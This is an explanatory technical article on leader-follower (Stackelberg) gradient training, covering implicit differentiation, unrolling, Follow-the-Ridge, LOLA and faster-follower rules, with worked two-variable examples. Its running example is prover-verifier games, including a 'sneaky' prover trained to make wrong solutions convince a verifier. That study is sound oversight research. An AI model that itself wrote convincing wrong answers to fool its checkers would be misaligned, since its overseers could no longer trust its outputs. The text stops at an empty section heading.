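# Leader-follower gradient training: differentiating through the other player's best response

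## Leaders, followers and why the order of play matters in training

Leader-follower gradient training is a family of methods for training two machine-learning models whose objectives depend on each other. At each training step, the update to one model, the leader, accounts for how the other model, the follower, will change in response. In ordinary training, each model is updated as though the other were fixed. The idea comes from economics. Heinrich von Stackelberg took Cournot's model, in which competing firms set their output simultaneously, and let one firm choose first. Games with that structure are now called Stackelberg games, as *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) recounts.

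One example is a game between a prover, a model that writes a solution to a problem with its reasoning, and a verifier, usually a smaller model that scores how likely the solution is to be correct. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, proposed training the two against each other. The verifier earns credit for the right answer, and the prover earns credit whenever the verifier answers yes, whether or not yes is correct. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, then tried the game at OpenAI with language models and grade-school mathematics problems. They prompted a single prover to play either a helpful role, rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, or a sneaky role, rewarded for incorrect solutions that convinced it. They wanted a verifier that is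 hard to fool and a prover whose solutions people can check.

### Losses, gradients and two models at once

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce a loss, which is a single number measuring how badly the model does on its data. A common loss for a verifier is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the verifier gave to the correct answer. The loss is about 0.1 if the verifier is 90% sure that a correct solution is correct, and 2.3 if it is 90% sure that a wrong solution is correct. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, showing how fast the loss changes as that parameter increases. Gradient descent moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction to the gradient, then repeats with fresh data.

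With fixed data, this amounts to moving downhill on the loss. But the verifier's data are the prover's solutions, and the prover's reward depends on the verifier's score. Write θ for the leader's parameters and φ for the follower's. Each player's loss depends on both sets of parameters, L₁(θ, φ) for the leader and L₂(θ, φ) for the follower, but each player controls only its own set. The simplest way to train such a pair is simultaneous gradient descent, in which both players step at once, each down its partial gradient, the slope of its own loss with the other's parameters held fixed. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that a model's updates reduce a single quantity when it trains alone, but the combined updates of two models with different losses generally do not, so nothing guarantees that the pair settles.

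### Equilibria and who moves first

Because the players have no common minimum to reach, researchers describe the possible resting points of such a game as equilibria. These are defined using the best response, which is the follower's optimal parameters for a given setting of the leader's. A prover's best response gets the highest reward any prover could get against the current verifier, held fixed. At a Nash equilibrium, each player plays a best response to the other, so neither gains by changing alone.

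A Stackelberg equilibrium adds an order of play. The leader commits to the θ that minimises its loss L₁(θ, φ*(θ)), where φ*(θ) is the follower's best response to θ. *Implicit Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2020) uses local versions of both kinds of equilibrium, in which each player's choice only has to be better than nearby alternatives. Local definitions are usual for neural networks, whose losses have many local minima.

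The two equilibria can come apart in the prover-verifier game. Suppose the verifier ignores the prover's text, and the prover in consequence writes nothing informative. Anil and colleagues count this as a Nash equilibrium: a verifier that began to pay attention would find nothing to use, and a prover that began to write good proofs would earn nothing for them. A verifier that moves first can break the deadlock, because once it commits to a rule for checking proofs, the prover's best response is to supply proofs that pass. (Letting the prover lead has worse consequences, and Anil and colleagues have theorems to that effect.)

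We can calculate by hand how much the order of play affects the payoffs in an inspection game, where one party decides whether to check and the other decides whether to break a rule. The game below uses the running example's names and made-up payoffs, with the verifier's payoff first in each cell.

| | Prover works honestly | Prover bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier checks every line | −1, 0 | −2, −4 |
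| Verifier skims | 0, 0 | −6, 1 |

No cell is stable, because in each one a player would do better to switch. If the verifier skims, the prover does better to bluff. The verifier then does better to check, which makes honesty the prover's better choice, and once the prover is honest, the verifier does better to skim again. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes this instability as the defining feature of such games.

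When both sides choose at once, both randomise in the only equilibrium. The verifier checks one solution in five, the prover bluffs one time in five, and the verifier's average payoff is −1.2. If the verifier instead commits in advance to a checking rate that the prover can observe, it picks the same one in five, or slightly more. Bluffing then gains the prover nothing, so the prover works honestly, and the verifier's payoff rises to −0.2. The prover averages zero either way. *Recursive Inspection Games* proves more generally that in two-by-two games of this shape, the leader commits to the same probability it would have played anyway and does strictly better, while the follower is no worse off. The verifier behaves the same way in both versions of the game, so its whole gain comes from the prover's reply to the commitment.

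The effect of the order of play depends largely on whether the players' interests are opposed. In a zero-sum game one player's loss is the other's gain, while a general-sum game has no such restriction. Garrido-Merchán notes that in small zero-sum games with randomised choices, the order of play makes no difference to what each side can secure. It can matter in zero-sum games between neural networks, where Fiez and colleagues found resting points of simultaneous gradient descent that are Stackelberg equilibria but not Nash equilibria. The prover-verifier game is general-sum. When the correct answer is yes, both players do better if the verifier accepts, but when it is no, their interests conflict.

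### Why the two can go round in circles

A verifier trained only against the current prover learns that prover's habits, which can change. For example, the prover might often use the phrase "it clearly follows" in wrong solutions. Let *y* be how much more often the phrase appears in wrong solutions than in correct ones, and let *x* be how heavily the verifier penalizes it. In a simplified, zero-sum version of the game, the verifier gains *xy* and the prover loses the same amount.

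Suppose the phrase starts out common in wrong solutions. The verifier's gradient raises *x*, so the verifier penalises the phrase. While *x* is positive, the prover's reward improves as *y* falls, so training removes the phrase from wrong solutions until it is more typical of correct ones. The verifier's gradient then lowers *x* below zero, and the verifier begins to reward the phrase. Using the phrase in wrong solutions now raises the prover's reward, so *y* climbs and the cycle repeats. Each update is an improvement against the current opponent, but together the updates circle around the resting point *x* = *y* = 0, where the phrase carries no information and the verifier gives it no weight.

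Garrido-Merchán gives a numerical example with the same pair of payoffs. Both players start at 0.5 and use a step size of 0.1. After fifty rounds of simultaneous updates, their distance from the resting point has grown from 0.707 to 0.907. A smaller step slows the outward spiral but does not reverse it.

If the leader allows for one step of the follower's reply, it climbs *x*(*y* − 0.1*x*) instead of *xy*, because the follower's next position will be *y* − 0.1*x*. The leader's slope then changes from *y* to *y* − 0.2*x*. Half of that correction comes from using the follower's next position in place of its present one, and half from that next position's dependence on *x*. The more weight the verifier already puts on the phrase, the more the correction pushes against adding more, since extra weight would mostly drive the phrase out of wrong solutions. With this one change, the distance falls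 to 0.502 over the same fifty rounds.

An example with two scalars is weak evidence about large networks, but the same problem appears in them. The best-studied case is the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator makes images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. *Continuous-Time Analysis of Heavy Ball Momentum in Min-Max Games* (2025) lists limit cycles, orbits that neither converge nor diverge, among the behaviours that practitioners commonly see in GAN training. In a comparison in *Controlled-Minimax* (2026), which presents a method that borrows from control theory, the baseline gets stuck in a limit cycle.

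Other methods address the same problem without anticipating the reply, which matters when judging whether the leader's correction is worth its extra computation. In the extragradient method, both players take a trial step, measure their gradients there, and apply those gradients from where they started. On the *xy* game this shrinks the spiral at almost exactly the same rate per step as the leader's correction, with neither player leading. Kirchner and colleagues instead train in rounds. Each round's verifier starts afresh and learns from solutions by the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, so old tricks stay in its data. Their theory treats the verifier as a leader, but its gradient doesn't account for what the next prover will do.

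### The two parts of the leader's gradient

The leader can account for the follower's reply by using the total gradient, which is the slope of the leader's loss when the follower's parameters are treated as a function of the leader's. The total gradient is the sum of the partial gradient already described and a response term, which captures the effect of the follower's reply. For the verifier, the partial gradient gives the change that would reduce its errors if the prover kept writing as it does now. The size of the response term depends on how far the follower's best response moves when the leader shifts slightly, and on how much that movement changes the leader's loss. If a small change in the verifier doesn't change the prover's best strategy, the response term is zero and the ordinary update gives the same result.

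The term also vanishes in a zero-sum game when the follower is exactly at its best response. At that point, small changes in the follower's parameters don't affect its loss to first order, so they don't affect the leader's loss either, which is the negative of the follower's. The response term therefore matters when the game is general-sum, as with provers and verifiers, or when the follower has not finished adapting.

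### Followers that write text

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one according to these probabilities. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model so that texts with a high reward become more likely. The reward may come from a reward model trained on human preference judgements or from an automatic check. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes an automatic check in which a rule-based program compares each output with a reference solution and returns a numerical score. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward for drifting too far from a reference version of the model, which keeps the text from degenerating.

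The update is a policy gradient. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, the answers are scored, and the update raises the probability of the better ones and lowers that of the worse. For example, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) draws four answers per problem from a 7-billion-parameter model and rescales the verifier's scores within each group, so each answer is judged by how well it convinced the verifier relative to the other three. The gradient of expected reward is the average, over sampled answers, of the reward times the gradient of the answer's log-probability. The formula has no term for how the reward would change if the text changed slightly.

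An image generator outputs a grid of continuous values, each of which can change by a tiny amount. *How Generative Models Generate* (2026) explains that a fixed discriminator's output provides a differentiable signal for changing the generator's parameters. Text, however, consists of discrete tokens. A small change in the prover's parameters might move a token's probability from 0.40 to 0.41, but the sampled token either stays the same or becomes a different one. Sampling each token therefore breaks the gradient path from the verifier's score back to the prover's parameters, which is the reason Kirchner and colleagues give for using reinforcement learning.

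A response term is still possible despite the break, because expected reward, averaged over everything the prover might write, varies smoothly with the parameters of both models. But computing that term for a verifier that leads would require working out how the prover's entire training would have ended had the verifier been slightly different. In some of Kirchner and colleagues' runs, that training takes 4,000 or 8,000 reinforcement-learning steps per round, each based on an estimate from samples.

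The language model can also be the leader. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in which developers keep retraining the reward model on the language model's latest outputs. They treat the language model as the leader and the reward model as the follower, and they split the leader's gradient into the standard policy gradient and a "parameter-steering" term, their name for the response term. Garrido-Merchán instead treats the designer of the reward model as the leader in RLHF. The reward model is the easier follower, because it learns by ordinary gradient descent on a loss that the researchers can differentiate.

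The evidence has to show whether rules with a response term converge at all, and whether they converge to the right kind of point. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that for neural networks they have no formal guarantee of finding a Stackelberg equilibrium efficiently. The evidence also has to show how much computation the rules need, because Anil and colleagues judged the necessary gradients "often computationally challenging" and instead trained for a Nash equilibrium with plain alternating updates. Finally, it has to show whether the rules work when the follower is a language model that learns from its own sampled text.

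## How the leader's gradient is computed

The response term depends on how far the follower's best response moves when the leader's parameters change slightly, which ordinary training does not compute. One could estimate this by changing one of the leader's parameters slightly, retraining the follower to convergence, recording the change in the follower, and repeating for every other parameter. A leader with a million parameters would then need a million retrained followers for each step. Practical rules get all or part of this information from derivatives at the follower's current parameters or from a short simulation of its training.

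### Differentiating the best response

Suppose the follower has finished training against the leader's current parameters θ. Its parameters φ*(θ) minimise its loss L₂, so the slope of that loss is zero:

∂L₂/∂φ = 0 at (θ, φ*(θ))

This is the follower's first-order condition. It holds at the present θ and at every nearby θ too, because φ* is by definition the best response to each of them. A quantity that stays at zero while θ moves has a rate of change of zero. Two effects make up that rate: the leader's move changes the follower's slope directly, and the follower's own movement changes it again. Together they must cancel:

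C + H · dφ*/dθ = 0

Here H = ∂²L₂/∂φ² is the follower's Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of its loss. C = ∂²L₂/∂φ∂θ is the cross-derivative, which records how much each component of the follower's gradient changes when each of the leader's parameters does. Solving for the unknown gives

dφ*/dθ = −H⁻¹C

In words, the leader's move tilts the follower's loss by C, and the follower slides until the ground is level again. The more sharply the loss curves, the shorter the slide. The chain rule then gives the slope of the leader's loss L₁(θ, φ*(θ)):

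total gradient = ∂L₁/∂θ − CᵀH⁻¹ ∂L₁/∂φ

The part before the minus sign is the partial gradient, and the rest is the response term.

The derivation assumes that φ* exists as a smooth function of θ, which the implicit function theorem guarantees near any point where H has an inverse. *Beyond backpropagation*, a review of these methods by Zucchet and Sacramento (2022), traces the modern form of the theorem to lectures that Ulysse Dini gave in Pisa in 1877–78. It also gives an example where the condition fails. If the follower's loss is φ⁴ − θφ², it has a single minimum at φ = 0 when θ is negative, and two minima with a peak between them when θ is positive. At θ = 0, the second derivative at φ = 0 is zero, and the follower could go to either minimum as θ becomes positive.

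The zero-sum *xy* game fails the condition everywhere because the follower's loss is linear in y, so H is zero and the formula is undefined. Fiez and colleagues handle such games by adding a small regularising term that gives the follower's loss some curvature.

### The update rule

Fiez and colleagues turn the formula into a training rule by giving the leader the total gradient and the follower an ordinary gradient step:

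θ ← θ − γ₁ (∂L₁/∂θ − CᵀH⁻¹ ∂L₁/∂φ)

φ ← φ − γ₂ ∂L₂/∂φ, with γ₂ larger than γ₁

The rule takes every derivative at the current θ and φ, without first training the follower to its best response, so the first-order condition behind the formula holds only approximately. The follower's faster learning rate keeps the approximation tolerable. In an earlier paper by the same group, *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019), the ratio of the leader's learning rate to the follower's goes to zero as training proceeds.

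Zucchet and Sacramento give a bound under which the error in the total gradient grows at most in proportion to the follower's distance from its best response and the error in solving for H⁻¹. The bound requires the follower to be close to its best response already and its loss to be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2018), however, warn in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* that when the follower hasn't reached its best response, the implicit formula offers no control of the error, and the gradient it gives may not even point in a direction that lowers the leader's loss. Neural networks generally don't have strongly convex losses, so the warning is the safer guide for them.

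### A game with two variables

A small zero-sum game shows what each rule does. Let the leader choose x to minimise, and the follower choose y to maximise,

f(x, y) = −x²/2 + 2xy − y²/2

The slope of f is −x + 2y in x and 2x − y in y. Setting the follower's slope, the one in y, to zero gives the best response y = 2x. Substituting this into f gives 3x²/2, so the total gradient is 3x. The leader minimizes f, so its best choice is x = 0.

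The general formula gives the same answer. The follower's loss is −f, so H = 1 and C = −2, and the derivative of the leader's loss with respect to y is 2x − y. The total gradient is then (−x + 2y) + 2(2x − y) = 3x. Because f is quadratic, the terms in y cancel, and the leader gets the right gradient even when the follower is far from its best response. In general, the formula is exact only at the best response.

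The point (0, 0) is a Stackelberg equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium. If y stayed at 0, f would be −x²/2 and the leader would gain by moving in either direction. Choosing x = 0 is good for the leader only because the follower responds to x. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) uses the closely related function −x² + 5xy − y² to show that the two kinds of equilibrium differ.

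Near the resting point (0, 0), every rule moves x at rate ax + by and y at rate cx + dy, per unit of learning rate, with coefficients that depend on the rule. The eigenvalues of this motion solve λ² − Tλ + D = 0, where T = a + d and D = ad − bc. The players approach (0, 0) if both eigenvalues have negative real parts and move away if either has a positive real part. They circle as they do so if the eigenvalues have nonzero imaginary parts.

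Under simultaneous gradient descent, x changes at the rate x − 2y and y at the rate 2x − y. The Jacobian has trace T = 1 − 1 = 0 and determinant D = −1 + 4 = 3, so its eigenvalues are ±i√3. With infinitely small steps, the players would go round the same ellipse forever. With a real step of size s, the orbit grows by a factor of √(1 + 3s²) each step. At s = 0.1 that is about 1.5% a step, so the orbit doubles in size roughly every 47 steps.

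Under the rule of Fiez and colleagues, x changes at the rate −3x, and y still changes at the rate 2x − y. The trace T is now −4 and the determinant D is 3, so the eigenvalues solve λ² + 4λ + 3 = 0 and are −1 and −3. Both players move to the resting point without circling, because x's motion no longer depends on y and the players no longer reverse each other's moves. This carries over to larger zero-sum games because, as Fiez and colleagues showed in 2019, the leader's total gradient at an equilibrium does not change, to first order, when the follower moves.

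### Unrolling the follower's training

Unrolling avoids the inverse Hessian by simulating the follower's training and differentiating through the simulation. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, used it to train an image generator as the leader, with the discriminator as follower. Starting from the follower's current parameters φ⁰ = φ, the method runs K gradient steps with learning rate η,

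φᵏ⁺¹ = φᵏ − η ∂L₂/∂φ(θ, φᵏ)

and the leader then descends L₁(θ, φᴷ). Because each simulated step depends on θ, so does φᴷ, and the gradient again has two parts:

∂L₁/∂θ + (dφᴷ/dθ)ᵀ ∂L₁/∂φ, both at φᴷ

Automatic differentiation software computes the leader's gradient without further derivation. Only the leader's update uses the simulated steps, which are then discarded. The follower then takes one ordinary step from φ. With K = 0 simulated steps, this is standard GAN training. As K goes to infinity, the leader's objective approaches the true one.

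This method differs from the older practice of giving the discriminator several real steps for every generator step, where the generator trains against a better discriminator but still uses only the partial gradient. Metz and colleagues explain the difference through a common failure of GANs, in which the generator produces almost the same image every time. Against a fixed discriminator, the generator does best by producing whichever image the discriminator rates most likely to be real. The response term counters this because a discriminator that kept learning would soon lower its rating of that image.

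In the two-variable game, let the follower's simulated step be η = 0.1. Each step replaces y by y + 0.1(2x − y) = 0.9y + 0.2x, which closes a tenth of the gap between y and 2x. After K steps, therefore,

y_K = 2x + 0.9ᴷ (y − 2x)

This expression has slope 2(1 − 0.9ᴷ) in x, which is the simulated response after K steps. The true response is 2. Five steps give 0.82, or 41% of the true response, since 0.9⁵ = 0.590. Twenty steps give 1.76, or 88%, since 0.9²⁰ = 0.122.

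The leader's gradient is more accurate than those percentages suggest. The function f can also be written as 3x²/2 − (y − 2x)²/2. Putting y_K in place of y and writing r for 0.9ᴷ, the leader's unrolled objective is 3x²/2 − r²(y − 2x)²/2, and its slope is

3x + 2r²(y − 2x)

The second part is the error, and it shrinks with r². The players' motion then has T = −4(1 − r²), while D stays at 3. With five steps the eigenvalues are −1.30 ± 1.14i, so the players spiral inward quickly. From ten steps onward the eigenvalues are real, and at twenty they are −1.03 and −2.91, close to the −1 and −3 of the implicit rule.

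A leader can instead let the follower take K steps and use only the partial gradient at y_K. Its slope is then −x + 2y_K = 3x + 2r(y − 2x), and the error shrinks with r instead of r². Ten unrolled steps therefore give the leader exactly the same gradient as twenty plain ones. *Super-efficiency of automatic differentiation for functions defined as a minimum* (Ablin, Peyré and Moreau, 2020) shows that this pattern is general when leader and follower share one function: the error of the unrolled gradient is close to the square of the error of the partial one. The paper also notes that differentiating through the follower's steps usually takes about as much computation as the steps themselves. By that estimate, ten unrolled steps take about as much computation as twenty plain ones, so in a zero-sum game with a well-behaved follower, the response term gives the leader little that more follower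 training would not.

The response term rises and then falls as K grows. In the example it equals −2r(1 − r)(y − 2x), which is zero at K = 0, largest at about seven steps, and close to zero again after fifty. It approaches zero for large K because the follower approaches its best response.

### What stopping early leaves out

Differentiating through a long run requires keeping every intermediate state of the follower in memory. A common economy is to train the follower for many steps but differentiate through only the last K. Once the follower has nearly converged, each step multiplies the accumulated response by I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix, and adds −ηC. Going back K steps therefore gives

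dφ/dθ ≈ −η [I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + … + (I − ηH)ᴷ⁻¹] C

With infinitely many terms and a small enough η, the bracket times η would equal H⁻¹. Truncated unrolling is thus implicit differentiation with a truncated series in place of the inverse, as Shaban and colleagues prove. In the two-variable game, the full series 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) sums to 1, and its first five terms sum to 0.41.

Shaban and colleagues also bound what the missing terms are worth. If α is the smallest curvature of the follower's loss, the error in the leader's gradient is at most

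(1 − ηα)ᴷ / (ηα)

times the size of ∂L₁/∂φ and the largest effect that θ has on a single follower step. With η = 0.1, α = 1 and a single-step effect of 0.2, the bound on the error in the response is 2 × 0.9ᴷ, which is precisely the amount missing in the example.

The bound falls exponentially in K, at a rate that depends on α. Suppose the follower's loss curved a hundred times less in another direction, with α = 0.01. The same learning rate would then multiply the error in that direction by 0.999 at each step. Twenty steps would recover 2% of the response there, and reaching 88% would take about 2,100. Raising the learning rate would not solve this, because the steepest direction limits how large it can be. The best response contains the inverse of the curvature, so the follower moves furthest in flat directions when the leader shifts, and truncation tends to lose these largest movements.

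The simpler bound requires the follower's loss to be strongly convex everywhere. If the loss is strongly convex only around the last K steps, the bound that Shaban and colleagues prove has an extra factor of 2 for each earlier step that the calculation omits, which makes it too loose to be useful for long runs.

Researchers still disagree about how much this bias matters in practice. Shaban and colleagues report that in hyperparameter tuning and meta-learning, where a program learns the settings of another learning algorithm, a few steps often did about as well as the exact gradient in half the time. A more recent text, *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026), repeats the exponential bound, describes the bias as vanishing, and covers the extreme case K = 1, which needs no matrix products. In the two-variable game, K = 1 recovers a tenth of the response. *Memory-Efficient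 Gradient Unrolling for Large-Scale Bi-level Optimization* (2024) reports significant bias in large problems, where memory allows only a small K. The paper proposes a competing estimator, which is a reason to stress the problem, but the arithmetic of flat directions supports its claim.

### Follow-the-Ridge: correcting the follower instead

The rule of Wang, Zhang and Ba (2019), in *On Solving Minimax Optimization Locally*, leaves the leader's partial gradient alone in zero-sum games and changes the follower's step. They picture the best responses as a ridge running through the landscape of f. If the players stand on the ridge and the leader takes a step, the follower's gradient is zero, so the follower stays put and the pair ends up off the ridge. Their rule, Follow-the-Ridge, moves the follower sideways by the amount that the leader's step will require:

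θ ← θ − γ₁ ∂L₁/∂θ

φ ← φ − γ₂ ∂L₂/∂φ + γ₁ H⁻¹C ∂L₁/∂θ

The added term is the response −H⁻¹C multiplied by the leader's step −γ₁ ∂L₁/∂θ, so it estimates to first order how far that step moves the best response.

In the two-variable game, the point x = 1, y = 2 is on the ridge. The leader's slope there is −1 + 4 = 3, so with both learning rates at 0.1, x falls to 0.7. Under simultaneous descent y stays at 2, although the best response is now 1.4. Follow-the-Ridge adds 2 × (−0.3) = −0.6 to y, bringing it to exactly 1.4.

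At a general point (x, y), the rule moves x at rate x − 2y and y at rate (2x − y) + 2(x − 2y) = 4x − 5y. The trace is T = 1 − 5 = −4 and the determinant is D = −5 + 8 = 3, so the eigenvalues are −1 and −3, the same as for the implicit rule. Wang and colleagues show that near any equilibrium of a zero-sum game, the eigenvalues depend only on the follower's curvature and the curvature of the leader's loss along the ridge. The same two curvatures set the eigenvalues of the implicit rule, which is why the two rules match. Both rules have real eigenvalues, so neither circles the equilibrium.

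Each rule removes one direction of the feedback between x and the gap y − 2x. Under the implicit rule, x shrinks at a rate that doesn't depend on y, though the leader's moves still change the gap. Under Follow-the-Ridge, the gap shrinks at a rate that doesn't depend on the leader, but it still affects x, so the leader can move away from the equilibrium at first. From x = 1, y = 0, for example, the leader's partial gradient is −1 and its first step takes it to x = 1.1. It turns back once the follower has caught up.

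For general-sum games the partial gradient won't do, and the leader needs the total gradient as well as the corrected follower:

θ ← θ − γ₁ G

φ ← φ − γ₂ ∂L₂/∂φ + γ₁ H⁻¹C G

where G is the total gradient. In this form the rule uses the inverse Hessian in both updates.

### LOLA: one step of look-ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, came to a similar correction from reinforcement learning with several agents. In their method, LOLA, an agent improves the return it will get after the other agent has taken one ordinary learning step of size η. They approximate that future return by its value now plus the other agent's step times the slope in that direction, then differentiate. Rewritten with losses in place of returns, the update is

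θ ← θ − γ₁ (∂L₁/∂θ − η Cᵀ ∂L₁/∂φ)

LOLA's gradient differs from the total gradient only in that the follower's learning rate η replaces the inverse Hessian H⁻¹. This keeps only the first term of the series for H⁻¹. LOLA doesn't require a formal leader, and in many of the experiments by Foerster and colleagues both agents use it on each other.

In the two-variable game with η = 0.1, the correction adds 0.2(y − 2x) to x's motion, which becomes 0.6x − 1.8y. The follower still moves at 2x − y. The trace is T = 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 and the determinant is D = −0.6 + 3.6 = 3, so the eigenvalues are −0.2 ± 1.72i. The players circle almost as fast as under simultaneous descent, but they also drift inward. With discrete steps of size 0.1, the orbit shrinks by about 0.5% per step and halves in size after about 138 steps.

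Unrolling a single step with the same learning rate gives −0.38 ± 1.69i, nearly twice LOLA's damping. The difference arises because unrolling accounts for the change in the leader's own slope when the follower moves. Foerster and colleagues deliberately leave this effect out of LOLA because they aim to shape the other agent's learning. As in the *xy* game, about half of the one-step correction comes from anticipating the follower's next position and half from influencing it. LOLA keeps only the part from influencing it.

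For any η, the rule gives a trace of T = −4η and a determinant of D = 3. At η = 1 the eigenvalues are again −1 and −3, because η then equals the inverse of the follower's curvature, which is 1. A network has many curvatures, and one learning rate can't match all their inverses. In a direction of curvature 0.01 the inverse is 100, so a learning rate of 0.1 accounts for only a thousandth of the follower's eventual movement. LOLA is best understood as a model of the follower's next step, and it gives little information about where a fully trained follower would settle.

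Foerster and colleagues' correction is less accurate than unrolling but applies to more problems. Unrolling, as Metz and colleagues used it, needs a loss that is differentiable from end to end, and Foerster and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning generally doesn't have one. Their correction contains only one second-order quantity, the cross-derivative, and they derive a way to estimate it from sampled play.

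### A faster follower and no response term

The cheapest option drops the response term and relies on speed. Both players use partial gradients, and the follower's learning rate is τ times the leader's:

θ ← θ − γ₁ ∂L₁/∂θ

φ ← φ − τγ₁ ∂L₂/∂φ

If the follower updates fast enough, it stays near its best response, and in a zero-sum game the partial gradient there equals the total gradient. In the two-variable game, x changes at rate x − 2y and y at rate τ(2x − y), where τ is the follower's speed relative to the leader's. The matrix of this system has trace T = 1 − τ and determinant D = −τ + 4τ = 3τ. Since D is positive for every τ > 0, the motion is stable exactly when T is negative, which means τ > 1.

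The leader's loss curves downwards in x, which pushes x away from 0, while the follower's curvature pulls y towards its best response. The threshold for the follower's learning rate, relative to the leader's, is therefore the leader's curvature divided by the follower's, which is 1 here. Wang and colleagues give −3x² + 4xy − y² as an example where equal learning rates always diverge, and the same calculation puts its threshold at 6/2 = 3. Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, give an example with two variables on each side that becomes stable at τ = 2, and prove that a finite threshold exists much more widely.

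At τ = 2 the eigenvalues of the two-variable game are −0.5 ± 2.40i, so the players converge but circle faster than before. The circling stops only when τ reaches 7 + 4√3, or about 13.9. At τ = 20 the eigenvalues are −4 and −15, and as τ grows further the slower one approaches −3, the rate at which the implicit rule moves the leader.

Discrete steps narrow the range of usable speed ratios further. With a leader step of 0.1, the follower must be at least 1.43 times as fast as the leader, because discrete steps drift outward and need extra damping to offset the drift. It also can't be more than about 24.7 times as fast, or its own steps overshoot. A larger ratio requires the leader to take smaller steps, which is Wang and colleagues' main criticism of the method.

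The follower's extra speed and the unrolled steps both bring y closer to 2x. In zero-sum games, the two have the same effect in the limit of many steps, where the response term vanishes. Their effects differ in general-sum games, however many steps the follower takes. Fiez and colleagues wrote in 2019 that unrolling has the same effect as a timescale separation, which does not hold for general-sum games.

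### When the leader's loss is not the follower's gain

If the leader instead minimises f(x, y) + y while the follower still maximises f, the follower's best response remains y = 2x. Substituting this into the leader's loss gives 3x²/2 + 2x, so the total gradient is 3x + 2. The leader's best choice is now x = −2/3, with a loss of −2/3.

The partial gradient has not changed, because the added y does not contain x. Plain descent therefore still settles at x = 0, however fast the follower moves. That point is no longer a Stackelberg equilibrium, and it isn't a Nash equilibrium either, since the leader would gain by moving away if y stayed fixed. The players settle there only because the follower's response keeps the leader from moving away.

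Each of the other rules captures a fraction c of the follower's true response, and moves the resting point in the right direction by that fraction of the full shift. For unrolling, c = 1 − 0.9ᴷ, and for LOLA, c = η. At rest, y = 2x and the leader's gradient is 3x + 2c. Setting the gradient to zero gives x = −2c/3.

| Rule | Where x settles | Leader's loss there |
|---|---|---|
| Plain descent, faster follower | 0 | 0 |
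| LOLA, η = 0.1 | −0.07 | −0.13 |
| Unrolling, 5 steps | −0.27 | −0.43 |
| Unrolling, 20 steps | −0.59 | −0.66 |
| Implicit rule and Follow-the-Ridge | −0.67 | −0.67 |

In this game, stopping early changes where training ends up, and training longer with the same K does not correct this. Ablin and colleagues find a corresponding loss of accuracy in general when the leader and follower have different objectives. The partial gradient then does not approach the correct gradient, however well trained the follower is. The errors of the unrolled and implicit gradients shrink only in proportion to the follower's distance from its best response, whereas in the zero-sum case they shrink roughly with the square of that distance.

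The exception is a leader whose loss doesn't depend directly on its own parameters, as in most hyperparameter tuning. Its whole gradient comes from the follower's response, so there is no direct term for a truncated response term to be out of proportion with. Shaban and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, even one step of back-propagation then leads to a true stationary point. They also construct a problem with a direct dependence in which truncated unrolling never reaches a stationary point. Their good results with few steps come from tuning and meta-learning tasks, so they are weak evidence that truncation works for a leader such as a verifier, whose cross-entropy loss depends directly on its own parameters as well as on what the prover writes.

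## Proofs of local convergence

Fiez and colleagues' implicit rule, Follow-the-Ridge, LOLA and plain descent with a faster follower all settle in the two-variable game f(x, y) = −x²/2 + 2xy − y²/2, given suitable learning rates. That game is quadratic, so its second derivatives are the same everywhere, whereas those of a neural network's loss change during training. Most convergence proofs therefore study a small region around a resting point, where any smooth loss is nearly quadratic. They treat one round of updates as a map from the current parameters to the next and compute its Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives, at the resting point. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) uses a standard result called Ostrowski's theorem. If every eigenvalue of the Jacobian has absolute value below 1, the updates converge to the resting point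 from anywhere in some neighbourhood of it. Convergence is at least linear, meaning that the distance to the resting point shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step.

A local convergence theorem describes training that is already close to an equilibrium, and it usually doesn't specify how close training must be. Global theorems cover every starting point, but they need stronger assumptions about the losses or reach a weaker conclusion.

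### Equilibria that derivatives can identify

Proofs of this kind need a definition of equilibrium that refers only to derivatives at a single point. Fiez and colleagues call a pair (θ, φ) a differential Stackelberg equilibrium if it meets four conditions:

- the leader's total gradient is zero;
- the follower's gradient is zero;
- the follower's Hessian H is positive definite, so its loss curves upwards in every direction;
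- the Hessian of the leader's loss along the best response, L₁(θ, φ*(θ)), is positive definite too. Call this matrix S.

Every such point is a local Stackelberg equilibrium, but the converse can fail. In the zero-sum *xy* game the origin is a Stackelberg equilibrium, but the follower's loss has no curvature there, so the third condition does not hold. Fiez and colleagues prove that almost every smooth zero-sum game has no such exceptions. They also prove that a small smooth change to the loss shifts a differential Stackelberg equilibrium only slightly.

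### The implicit rule in zero-sum games

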